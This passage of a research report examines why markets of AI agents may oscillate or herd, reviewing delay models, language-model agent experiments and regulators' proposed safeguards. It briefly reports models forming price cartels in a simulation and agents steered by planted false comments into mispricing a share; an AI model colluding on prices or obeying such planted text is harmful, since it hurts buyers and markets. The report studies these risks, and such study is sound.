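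Clock differences are another obstacle to distinguishing copying from a shared reaction to news, because records from different firms may not show who moved first. According to *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (2023), US rules allow the clocks of automated trading systems to differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, while programs react in microseconds. A program that reacts in 100 microseconds could act 500 times within that margin.

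Volatility figures also can't show whether traders are following price moves or trading against them. Aldridge compares a market where traders buy after a rise and sell after a fall with one where the same number do the opposite. Both markets have the same volatility and volume. But if the traders move prices about as much as news does, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second.

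The order of price changes does distinguish the two. In this model, if news moves prices ten times as much as the traders do, it takes about 430 price changes to identify the market correctly 95 per cent of the time, but a sub-second crash contains about nineteen trades. A longer record could show that traders were reinforcing price movements, but not whether they did so because of delay, similar strategies or the market's rules.

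There is even less evidence on newer AI agents. In July 2026, US lawmakers questioned the SEC about the safety of trading by AI agents after the broker Robinhood released tools for it, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Officials at the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund also warned that year of volatility or herding. These questions and warnings concern what such agents might do and cannot replace a reconstruction of what agents did in an actual crash.

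## Experiments with language-model agents: shared resources, prices and trading

Researchers who build agents on a large language model can choose the model, write the instructions and repeat the run, whereas nobody outside a trading firm can read the rules its programs follow. Each agent reads a description of its situation, writes out some reasoning and returns a choice. Since 2025, several groups have tested these agents in versions of the bar problem, the minority game, a capacity auction, a price war and a stock market.

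Most of these experiments test whether agents make similar choices, and few provide evidence about delay. Every model they used was available by May 2026, and many were small or cheap versions. The leading companies have since released much stronger models, which may behave differently.

### Too many requests for a fixed supply

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had three or four agents decide in each round whether to request one unit of a resource when only one or two units were available. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit and there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it made no request and the others asked for more than was available. Otherwise it lost a point. Agents saw the number of requests in the last five to ten rounds.

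The main comparison had four agents and a capacity of two. Smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the system in 53.8 per cent of rounds, and larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5 per cent. As a benchmark, Mori and Johnson used agents that request at random, with a probability that makes average demand equal capacity. Such agents would overload the system in 31.25 per cent of rounds, or 25.9 per cent with three agents and a capacity of one.

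This benchmark is hard to match for agents told to maximize their own payoff. If the other three agents toss fair coins, a request wins half the time and holding back wins only one time in eight, so each agent has a reason to request more often. Under the payoff rules, agents that choose at random each have a reason to change unless they all request about 65 per cent of the time. At that rate, overload occurs in about 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models had overload rates close to this, and only the larger ones were clearly worse.

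Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning made the agents request at the same moments. Their runs with three agents of the same personality point to a simpler cause, which is that the agents requested often. Overload occurred in 25 per cent of rounds when the prompt described every agent as cautious, 70 per cent for contrarians, 81 per cent for trend-followers and 89 per cent for optimists. Yet the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round, with correlations typically about 0.15 or less. Three independent agents that each request 80 per cent of the time would overload the system in about 90 per cent of rounds, so the optimists' similarly high request rates could explain their overload even if they did not coordinate their timing.

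The difference between larger and smaller models is also uncertain. Across the 43 runs, Mori and Johnson varied the number of agents, the capacity, the model size, the personalities and the method of adding randomness, often several at once. They acknowledge that this may have confounded the comparison, and they give no error margins. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with another of their figures. Overload among four agents takes at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5 per cent means the average agent contributed to overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. But they place 19 of the 20 large-model agents from the four-agent runs in a cluster whose members contributed to overload in only 21 per cent of rounds on average.

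A larger population of identical agents produced no rush. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), 20 agents, all running on GPT-4o, walked around a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. The prompt gave the agents no goal, and only those inside learned whether the bar was crowded. In all ten runs, attendance climbed to the threshold and then stayed slightly above it. Agents inside chose to stay put in 76.5 per cent of their actions when the bar was not crowded and in 42.4 per cent when it was.

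The agents started from scattered positions and moved one step at a time, so they did not all arrive together. Those that had been inside longest were the least likely to leave. Staggered arrival and reluctance to leave would both dampen a rush, although Takata and colleagues did not vary either one. Agents gathered in groups before entering the bar, but when the researchers changed the word "bar" to "library", the agents went in separately.

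### Copies that make the same choice

Games that reward players for choosing differently test similarity more directly. Ballestero and colleagues, whose work is summarized in *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), paired each of 16 models with a copy of itself. When the game rewarded different choices, the copies still made the same choice 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for humans. Sinishaw and colleagues told agents that they were playing with copies of themselves, but several models with downloadable weights still did worse than equilibrium play when they needed to choose differently.

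In a repeated game, agents have a history that might help them choose different sides. Chong and colleagues had 11 agents play the minority game, in which those on the less popular side win a point and the others lose one. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to low reasoning effort, and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All received the same prompt, which showed the last three winning sides and the agent's own record, but not which models the others used. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the results come from the last 50.

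The table shows how many more points per round the stronger model's agents earned than the weaker model's. It also gives two theoretical predictions of this difference, one for when the stronger agents all follow the same rule and one for when they split between the two sides as well as possible.

| Agents on the stronger model | Share of the population | Measured advantage | Predicted if they herd | Predicted if they divide |
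|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The results match the herding prediction. The choices of any two stronger agents had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25, while those of the weaker agents were almost uncorrelated. Each agent lost 0.26 points a round when all 11 used the weaker model, about the same as if they had tossed coins, and 0.40 when all 11 used the stronger model.

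### The adoption threshold

The herding prediction comes from a short calculation. Suppose the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, which each chooses with probability ½ + ε. Each stronger agent detects this lean and chooses the opposite side with probability q. Count an agent as +1 if it is on the side the weaker agents favour and −1 if it is on the other. A weaker agent then averages

(½ + ε) − (½ − ε) = 2ε,

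and a stronger agent averages

(1 − q) − q = −(2q − 1).

If stronger agents make up a fraction f of the population, the average over everyone is

D = 2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.

While D is positive, the side that the weaker agents favour is the majority, so the stronger agents usually win by opposing it. As f grows, their own votes count for more, until they become the majority on the other side. The balance tips where D = 0, at the share

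f\* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

Chong and colleagues estimated ε from a population with only weaker agents and q from the runs with one stronger agent. With ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, the formula gives a threshold of 0.14. The measured advantage disappeared at a share of about 0.13.

The formula also implies that a more reliable model becomes crowded sooner. If q were 1, the threshold would be only 0.07. In a very large population, agents that herd would go from an advantage of 2q − 1 + 2ε to a disadvantage of the same size as soon as they passed the threshold. Agents that divided themselves perfectly would keep an advantage of 2ε/f.

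The close match between 0.13 and 0.14 is partly luck. With so few runs, the prediction has a 95 per cent range of 0.07 to 0.25, and the measured value is interpolated between the results for one agent and two. The lone stronger agent's advantage of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so it may not exist.

The reversal with six agents is better supported, since it appeared in both runs, but it does not prove that the stronger model was responding to the weaker agents' lean. Six of 11 agents that follow any common rule will tend to be the majority, whichever side they choose. A rule unrelated to that lean would give −0.28, almost the same as the herding prediction. A middling model at the same share might lose just as badly. Chong and colleagues suggest testing this to separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of its strength.

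### Why private random numbers did not help

Identical agents could avoid herding if each sometimes tossed a coin. If every stronger agent does so with probability r, the strength of their common lean falls from 2q − 1 to (1 − r)(2q − 1), and the threshold rises. To keep an advantage at a share f above the original threshold, r must be greater than

1 − 2ε(1 − f) / [(2q − 1)f].

With the estimates above, this means tossing a coin for at least 26 per cent of choices when there are two stronger agents, 56 per cent when there are three and 86 per cent when there are six. The right rate therefore depends on how many others use the same model, which the agents did not know.

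Chong and colleagues tested a weaker form of the remedy by giving every agent a private random number each round, which it could use or ignore. The correlation between stronger agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but barely changed when there were three. When there was only one stronger agent, it lost its advantage. The advantage stayed near zero with two or three stronger agents and was −0.24 in the single run with six.

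One reason is that the agents made little use of the number. The stronger agents' choices matched the obvious rule (choose A if the number is below one half) 58 per cent of the time, which suggests that about a sixth of their choices depended on the number. The weaker agents mentioned the number in 88 per cent of their explanations but matched the rule only 52 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Their behaviour also changed once they had numbers, so the test did not isolate the effect on the stronger agents.

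Randomness is more reliable when ordinary code adds it after the model has answered. Mori and Johnson found that reversing 15 per cent of final choices kept decisions more random than relying only on temperature, the model setting that controls how varied its wording is. But even perfect randomization gains agents little when many of them use the same model. With six stronger agents out of 11, the formula limits their payoff to about 0.065 points a round.

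### Whether bids settle down

Agents that share a resource can also waste money by bidding against each other. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested this with agents running on Gemini Pro. In one game, each agent receives network capacity in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid. The other game is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In both games, agents would do best if they all held back, but each can gain by bidding or producing more. Whether play converged depended on the agents' instructions and on what they could see.

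| Instructions or information | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximize this round's payoff | Play converges to the Nash equilibrium |
| Maximize the total over a stated number of rounds | Agents change their actions slowly, and the result depends on their first moves |
| Number of rounds not stated | Unstable play that varies greatly between models |
| Advice on cooperating, with each agent's moves visible | Bids fall towards the best joint outcome |
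| Several agents who see only the total | Somewhat erratic play |

In the capacity game with two agents, each bids 0.5 at equilibrium and nets 0.5. With the advice, one pair cut their bids to 0.1 and 0.2 in the second round, and the lower bidder netted 0.57. In a Cournot game, two agents cut production from 5 units each to the jointly best 3.75 by the fifth round. Yao and colleagues conclude that language-model agents tend to cooperate if given the chance. But the prompt they print for the capacity game includes an explanation of why low bids help everyone and instructions to match low bids and punish high ones, so the result from that game is weak evidence that agents would cooperate unprompted.

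The erratic play is a worse sign for markets, because a market price, like the total in these games, is a single figure that combines everyone's actions. Payoffs in the games depend on the other agents only through the sum of their actions, so the total is all the information an agent needs. Yao and colleagues think the agents were also trying to judge whether others were behaving fairly, which they could not do from a total.

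The same prompt included a reminder that an opponent had not yet seen the agent's latest bid. One agent took this into account and kept its bid low for another round instead of retaliating. Agents in the Huberman-Hogg model never allow for delay in this way. A run without the reminder would show whether a language model does so unaided.

Restraint may also disappear if users copy whichever strategies earn most. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies as code, some to benefit the group and some to benefit the individual user. They then simulated 512 users who tended to imitate higher earners. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and total welfare ended up low.

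In one of their games, each contribution to a common fund doubles in value, and all members share the result equally. A contributor gets back half of what it put in when the group has four members, but only 3 per cent when it has 64, so agents in larger groups have less reason to contribute. Reward-based selection calmed Hogg and Huberman's population because the agents that moved against the swings earned the highest rewards. Here the highest rewards go to agents that benefit from others' contributions without making their own, so selection harms the group.

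### Firms that undercut themselves into bankruptcy

In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five firms run by language models sold the same product for 365 simulated days. Each day, every firm set a price and bought stock at $1 a unit. About 30 customers arrived, and each bought from the cheapest of the one, three or five firms it could see. Each firm started with $500, paid $2 a day in overheads and a 5 per cent tax on its cash, and closed for good when its cash fell below zero.

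When customers compared three firms, the result depended on the model. With Gemini 3 Flash, firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and 87 per cent went bankrupt. The survivors then charged 3.42 times cost. With GPT 5.4, 67 per cent went bankrupt and the final price was 3.69 times cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firm went bankrupt and the price settled at 1.94 times cost. The figures for each model come from three runs, with 15 firms in total.

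The market's rules made it hard for firms to survive even if none sold below cost. If the tax is due daily, as the equations imply, a firm that sells nothing, or sells only at cost, runs out of money in about 51 days. If customers were spread evenly over five firms, each firm would sell about six units a day and need to charge at least $1.33 a unit to cover its overheads.

Karten and colleagues then added "stabilizing firms", which were instructed never to sell below cost or follow rivals' price cuts. When each customer saw only one firm, having three stabilizing firms out of five kept bankruptcies to 13 to 20 per cent for all three models. When each customer compared three firms, more than 80 per cent of firms still went bankrupt with Gemini and GPT. For GPT, that was worse than with no stabilizing firms, although the difference is only a few firms. Making all five firms stabilizing cut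 Gemini's rate to 7 per cent.

When customers compared all five prices, more than 65 per cent of firms failed with every model, even if all five firms were stabilizing. This is probably because the cheapest firm then gets every customer, so the other four can keep sensible prices above cost, sell nothing and go bankrupt. Showing customers more prices made this market less stable, and better judgement by the firms could not fully offset the effect.

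Training worked better than instructions alone. Karten and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model with downloadable weights, by rewarding it for keeping the market healthy. In markets with the trained firms, the survival rate of untrained rivals rose from zero to 68 per cent. However, the trials lasted only 32 days, and the rivals were fixed copies of the original model that could not learn to exploit a firm that held its price.

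Across 20 models, size did not predict a model's score on a combined measure of stability, honesty, welfare and profit. Mistral 7B scored higher than Gemma 3 27B, and a Hermes model with 405 billion parameters scored lower than a Llama model with 3 billion. The measure also covers a second market, for used cars, where buyers had to spot fraudulent sellers. According to Karten and colleagues, leading models in another simulation, Vending-Bench Arena, formed price cartels instead of undercutting each other.

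### Bubbles in mixed markets

In a share market, forecasts can be self-fulfilling. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a 2008 experiment over 50 periods, replacing the human forecasters with six language-model agents. The price in each period is the agents' average forecast for the next period, plus a dividend of 3, divided by 1.05. If every agent forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the value the dividends justify. If every agent forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a shared mistake is barely corrected. By contrast, agents that expect a server to be crowded avoid it, which reduces the crowding.

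For each of 15 models, Saxena and colleagues first ran markets with six copies of that model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

| Result with six copies | Models |
|---|---|
| A bubble in every run | o3, o3-mini, Qwen3-14B, OLMO3-7B-Think |
| A bubble in 40 per cent of runs | Qwen3-32B |
| No bubble, with prices at or near 60 | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash |
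| No bubble, but mostly biased forecasts | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5-7B, OLMO3-7B-Instruct, two small DeepSeek R1 models |

Five of the six human groups had produced bubbles. Among the language models, those of middling ability seemed most prone to bubbles, because they could extrapolate an accelerating trend but did not work out what the share was worth. When the researchers switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning and changed nothing else, its bubbles disappeared.

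They then built a market from six different models, only two of which (Qwen3-14B and OLMO3-7B-Think) had formed bubbles in markets made up of their own copies. About half of 50 runs produced a bubble, sometimes after a long calm period, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. Mixing the models did not prevent bubbles because the steadier models changed their behaviour. Prices rose higher than they could have if Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60.

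Placing one of these two models among five copies of Qwen3-14B made the change easier to see. Both began by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. Gemini 3 Flash did so by predicting what the others would forecast. It earned 536 points a period against their 388, and bubbles grew and burst faster than with six Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini was more cautious and earned 320, less than its rivals, but bubbles took longer to form. Gemini's success is consistent with Aldridge's theoretical result that profit-seeking traders do better by trading with a herd than against it.

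Some models may have recognized the experiment. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes mentioned the pricing equation, which was not in the prompt, and o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Mini could identify the original study when asked. None of them could report how high prices rose in its bubbles. Still, a model that forecasts exactly 60 in a famous experiment might be less steady in an unfamiliar market.

### Agreement between different models

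Using agents from several companies would not prevent herding if their models tend to make the same decisions. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found about 60 per cent agreement on wrong answers, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). Ross and colleagues asked whether such agreement extends to trading and is greater among more capable models.

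The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the share's price relative to its value, its recent price movement, its volatility and analysts' opinions. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and included small versions of GPT-5 and Gemini. For each model, the researchers removed the part of its trades explained by the gap between price and value. They then measured how closely the remaining parts agreed between the models in each of the 21 possible pairs.

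Pairs of more capable models agreed more. The pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company together accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in agreement when capability was measured one way, and 58 per cent when it was measured another way. Only capability had a statistically significant effect.

If N agents have leftover trades with variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

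ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

Adding agents shrinks only the second term. In this experiment σ² was 0.021 and the first term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of agents would remove only about half of the variance.

The statistics are weaker than they look because the 21 pairs come from seven models and so are not independent. Only three of the pairs came from the same company, too few to show that the company makes no difference. Weaker models may simply be more erratic, and random variation lowers the correlation between two models even if they have the same underlying tendencies. Averaging five answers per scenario, as Ross and colleagues did, removes only part of this variation. Not all agreement is harmful, because the leftover trades can include sensible reactions to analysts' opinions.

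Agreement among the agents was useful when they had good information. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues mixed traders running on one language model with others that traded at random, and changed the share's true value twice. The more language-model traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With only language-model traders, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously.

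The result reversed when every agent read eight comments each round falsely claiming that the reported value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language-model traders, the error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Neutral comments did not have this effect. With the false comments, Sonnet's trades moved the price in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for Haiku and 68 per cent for Gemini.

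The comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so much of this error came from following instructions. Different models that obeyed the same comments would have made the same mistake, and simple programs might have too. The experiment shows more clearly that a shared false source is dangerous than that capable models are. Ross and colleagues found that correlation rose with capability in isolated scenarios, but they did not test whether this makes a market less stable.

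### The age of the agents' information

None of these experiments varied the delay. Firms in Agent Bazaar always saw the previous day's prices, and the forecasters in Machine Spirits always predicted two periods beyond the latest price they knew. In the minority game, every agent knew the last result before choosing again. Old information may have contributed to the instability in these markets, but the experiments cannot show how much.

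The agents also chose simultaneously in nearly every case. This lets similar agents rush to the same choice even when their information is current, as with the hundred identical programs that all review a current report at the same instant. Small changes to the existing designs would separate the effects of delay and simultaneous choice. Chong and colleagues' agents could receive results from five rounds earlier, with the same models and prompt, and the firms in Agent Bazaar could change their prices one at a time. If older results produced longer swings, delay would be contributing. If the firms still undercut each other to bankruptcy while seeing current prices and taking turns, neither delay nor simultaneous choice could be the main cause.

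## What the results imply for markets among AI agents

A market can stay stable as its agents get faster if their information gets proportionally fresher. In the Huberman-Hogg model, stability depends on the response slope and on the review rate multiplied by the age of the information. In the worked example with a slope near 3.4, the allocation settles only if that product is below about 0.57. If information is one second old, each agent can review its choice at most about once every 1.75 seconds on average. Agents that review a hundred times as often need information no more than 10 milliseconds old.

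The limit applies to each agent's review rate, not to the market's total number of decisions. A million agents that each review once an hour make about 280 decisions a second, but in the example they could rely on reports up to 34 minutes old.

Accuracy can matter as much as speed, because agents that estimate payoffs better respond more sharply to small differences. If new agents' errors were half as large (σ = 0.25 instead of 0.5 in the example) and they reviewed their choices ten times as often, they would need information about 32 times as fresh to avoid oscillation. With a slope of 1 or less, agents could review at any rate without causing oscillation.

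These figures come from a model with two resources and no prices. Evidence from simulations and computer networks supports the general relationship between delay and instability, but nobody has yet tested it by varying the delay in a market of language-model agents.

### Delays that faster computers leave in place

Faster computers shorten the time a language-model agent needs to reason, but they may shorten its review interval by the same proportion. Suppose an agent reads the prices, reasons for ten seconds, acts and immediately starts again. Its information is always one full review interval old when it acts, and this remains true if the model runs ten times faster. With a slope of 3.4, a population of such agents would keep overshooting at either speed, even if they started at different moments. They would settle if they paused between decisions for random periods averaging twice their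 reasoning time, according to a calculation made for this report.

Other delays hardly depend on computing speed. A signal in optical fibre takes about 28 milliseconds to travel from London to New York. A server ordered today may take months to arrive, so its buyer has to guess a future price, as in the cobweb model. If a supplier publishes its spare capacity once an hour, an agent that checks every second reads the same figure 3,600 times.

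When settlement, the final exchange of money for what was sold, is slow, the seller learns late whether the deal went through and cannot reuse the money in the meantime. Slow settlement can therefore lower the review rate as well as make information older. A late report makes information older without the compensating drop in the review rate.

Supply chains combine several of these delays. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply chain in which language-model agents made the decisions at each stage. The agents' short-sightedness and self-interest amplified the chain's inefficiencies, and sharing information reduced the problem. A supplier that sees final sales directly does not have to wait for them to show up in its customers' orders. But shared information is also more complete, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from getting information sooner.

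### Private gains and shared losses

An agent can gain from a sharper or faster response that would hurt everyone if all agents adopted it. In the worked example with σ = 0.5 and reports one review interval old, the population is stable and agents earn 6.20 on average. One agent that halves its errors earns about 6.24, because it chooses the better resource more often. If all agents do the same, the market becomes unstable. In this report's approximate numerical solution, the share of agents using resource 1 swings between roughly 40 and 85 per cent, and the average payoff drops to about 6.1.

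Once the swings begin, agents may start to gain by reacting less to reports. With two equal resources, a cycle near the stability limit lasts between two and four delays, so a report is more than a quarter of a cycle old and points to the wrong resource more often than the right one. Self-interested agents may therefore push a market to the edge of instability but not far beyond it. Mitzenmacher's greedy tasks behaved this way when reports were moderately old.

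In other markets, the incentive to act quickly persists. Kephart's short-sighted sellers gained by repricing more often, even during a price war, and senders in Scherrer and colleagues' network gained by switching paths at once.

An operator's incentive to reduce the swings also depends on its size. A company that runs one agent in a thousand suffers almost none of the harm from the swings it helps to cause, while one that runs a third of the agents suffers a substantial part of it and so has a reason to make them less responsive. Concentration might therefore reduce the swings, although it would also make collusion easier and increase the damage from a shared fault.

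### The case for concern

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect AI agents to form an economic layer, trading at speeds and scales that people cannot directly oversee. They call this layer a "sandbox economy" and think it is likely to emerge unplanned, with few barriers between it and the human economy. A crash among agents could then spread to people's savings and jobs. They also predict "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants bargain more and more often because each user wants the best deal.

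In the delay model, that race would raise the review rate. Whether it caused swings would depend on how quickly news of each bargain reached the other assistants. Tomašev and colleagues cite the 2010 flash crash as a warning, but the crash is better evidence that buyers can vanish suddenly than that fast agents overshoot. Their case for barriers does not depend on which mechanism starts a crash. They suggest, for example, that agents could trade in a separate currency, with controls on its exchange for ordinary money.

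*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists destabilising dynamics as one of seven risk factors. The others include selection pressures and network effects.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give a more specific example in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department. A few sellers offer similar insurance or energy, and many agents shop for consumers. When one seller cuts its price slightly, many agents switch to it. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which also raises its price.

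This cycle occurs only if the price rises too late. If the seller raised it a little with each new customer, the rush would end once its price matched the next-cheapest seller's. Stability also depends on how often buyers review their choices. Suppose households choose between two energy suppliers using day-old prices. If each household reviews its choice once a year, the formula for two resources gives a stable market up to a response slope of about 570. If agents review it every day, the limit falls to about 2.3. Shopping agents could therefore destabilize a market that has been calm for decades, even if the delay in price information stayed the same. A contract that tied households to a supplier for a year would prevent this.

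The Bank of England is mainly concerned that agents will act alike. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June 2026 that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in times of stress, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* noted that trading firms were using the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk work. But firms might let them make trading decisions if the systems began to outperform older models in tests.

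Firms have already given agents some freedom. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. In it, 46 per cent of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent had deployed agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services generally, so they do not show how many agents trade. In its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026, the Bank said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and the dynamics between them.

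Business Quarter reports that the Bank also worries that agents could move deposits faster, leaving institutions and regulators less time to respond. Speed can do harm by itself in this case. Each withdrawal in a bank run gives other depositors more reason to leave, so a run is more like programs crowding onto one machine to share results than like an overshoot. Fresher information would not stop it. If agents check a bank's condition every hour and people used to check it every day, a run could develop about 24 times faster, while the central bank would still need the same time to arrange a loan.

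### Why agent markets might steady themselves

Evidence is mixed on whether AI agents judge value better than the people they replace. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a trading experiment known for producing bubbles among people. The models priced the asset near its true value and showed only a slight tendency towards bubbles. However, *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that language-model traders extrapolated recent price changes and reproduced several classic patterns from human experiments. Results from one model and market design are therefore a poor guide to another.

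Arbitrage could also steady prices. In Steiglitz and colleagues' market, speculators did this by storing food. But nobody can store idle server time, so a speculator in computing power would need contracts for future use or customers willing to postpone their work.

Aldridge identifies another limit in a model where some traders always follow the latest price movement and others learn whichever strategy pays. For traders charged a fee on each trade, trading against the trend is never profitable, but following it can be if enough others do. When 15 per cent of the learning traders started out following the trend, learning reduced that share to about 1 per cent. When 40 per cent did, the share rose to 98 per cent, and falls in price lasted 3.6 periods on average instead of 2.6.

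The model has no outside price that traders could use to judge the asset's value. Computing power has a use and a running cost, so arbitrageurs in a market for it would have more basis for estimating its value. Where they lack that basis, an exchange could pay market makers a rebate to trade against trend-followers. In Aldridge's model, such a rebate lets market makers withstand more trend-following before they withdraw. A flat fee on all trades can drive out trend-followers, but it never makes trading against them profitable.

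Forecasts can help too, if the agents allow for one another's reactions. Contracts already slow much of the trade in computing power, since cloud providers sell reserved capacity for terms of one or three years. Agents might also learn from experience to wait, to average several reports or to ignore small differences. An agent is most likely to learn this when it can detect the swings and gains by reacting less, and least likely when its restraint helps everyone but itself. Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation whose agents hold back from a shared resource soon loses out to those whose agents do not.

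### Measures and what they change

The following measures act on different parts of the problem, and some are within reach of a single firm.

| Measure | What it changes | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent batch auctions | When agents trade, and the value of being slightly faster | An exchange or trading platform |
| Trading halts | The review rate, which falls to zero for a time | An exchange, or a regulator across several exchanges |
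| Rate limits | The review rate | A platform or a supplier of price data |
| Randomized timing | How many agents act at the same moment | Developers or a platform |
| Forward contracts | The response slope | Buyers and sellers, by agreement |
| Diversity of models | The response slope and the similarity of errors | Firms that deploy agents, or a regulator |

### Whether batch auctions cure old information

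Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) to curb the race to trade against outdated quotes. An exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. They studied the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index, whose prices briefly diverge when one reacts to news before the other. The typical opportunity to profit from such a gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed, so the race affected who made the money and not how much there was to make.

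Suppose a market maker takes a millisecond longer than its fastest rival to react to news. In continuous trading, the rival can exploit that delay whenever news arrives. If trades are instead batched every 100 milliseconds, the market maker usually has time to correct its old price before anyone can trade on it. The rival has an advantage only if the news arrives in the last millisecond before a batch, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. Even then, several fast traders would have to compete on price for the outdated quote.

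But batching can also create old information. Suppose agents must choose a server before each auction and know only the last result. They now act simultaneously on a figure that is one round old. If a fraction k of them reconsiders in each round, every auction multiplies the gap from equilibrium by

1 − k(1 + s).

With s = 3.4, this is −0.76 at k = 0.4, so the swings fade, and −1.2 at k = 0.5, so they grow. For the swings to fade at this slope, fewer than about 45 per cent of agents can reconsider each round. If all of them reconsider every round, the swings fade only if the slope is below 1.

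Which effect is stronger depends on the form of the bids. If agents can bid for an hour on either server, whichever costs less, with a maximum price for each, the auction can produce prices at which both servers fill up. Agents then do not have to guess what the others will do, and the last price no longer matters much. If each server had a separate auction, agents would have to guess again. The designer of a computing market would therefore do better to allow either-or bids than to hold auctions more often.

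Batching doesn't change decisions that agents make before the auction, which is why prices still cycled in Steiglitz and colleagues' daily food auction. It also doesn't stop agents from following a trend, as Aldridge's traders did in a market that executed orders in batches. Its main drawback is that orders have to wait. A tenth of a second is trivial for a shopping agent but may matter to a firm that hedges on several exchanges. If only one exchange adopted batching, it might lose customers to rivals that trade continuously.

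### Halts, waiting periods and rate limits

Breeden said that the Bank and its partners were considering whether markets need safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The five-second pause in 2010 is encouraging, because buyers returned afterwards, but it is a single case. Halts worked less well in China in January 2016, when a new rule stopped share trading for the day after a 7 per cent fall. This happened on two of the rule's first four days, and regulators then suspended it. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins.

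A halt helps a market where traders doubt the data or need time to find buyers, but it does little to prevent overshooting. Suppose the two servers from the first section have 95 programs on A and 5 on B, and all switching stops for four seconds. The report is then correct. But when switching resumes, ten programs leave A every second and keep leaving for four seconds after the split is even, so the next swing is as wide as the last.

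Reid and colleagues suggest automatically pausing or rate-limiting agents when monitoring shows many of them switching together. For markets like their energy example, they also propose mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, so that sellers, regulators and other agents have time to respond. These delays could backfire in the delay model, because if agents cannot change a decision while they wait, their information is older by the time they act. In the worked example, agents with reports 0.3 review intervals old are stable, but a mandatory wait of 0.4 intervals brings the total delay to 0.7 and starts an oscillation. The waiting period would be safer if agents could cancel a decision when they received newer information, or if it also made them decide less often.

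A rate limit reduces the review rate without making information older. Fischer's convergence theorem for network traffic requires a limit of this kind. Nobody knows the response slope of a real market exactly, so a platform would have to set the limit cautiously and adjust it. A strict limit also slows the response to real changes. If agents may move only once an hour, many will keep sending work to a server long after it has failed, unless the rules make an exception for emergencies.

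The limit should apply to an order or an account rather than to each agent, because otherwise a company could have ten agents take turns moving the same work. A platform should also stagger quota renewals, since resetting everyone's quota at midnight would invite a rush then. A charge for each search, as Kephart and colleagues suggested, would avoid a fixed limit but is easier for rich users to ignore.

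### Random timing, contracts and different models

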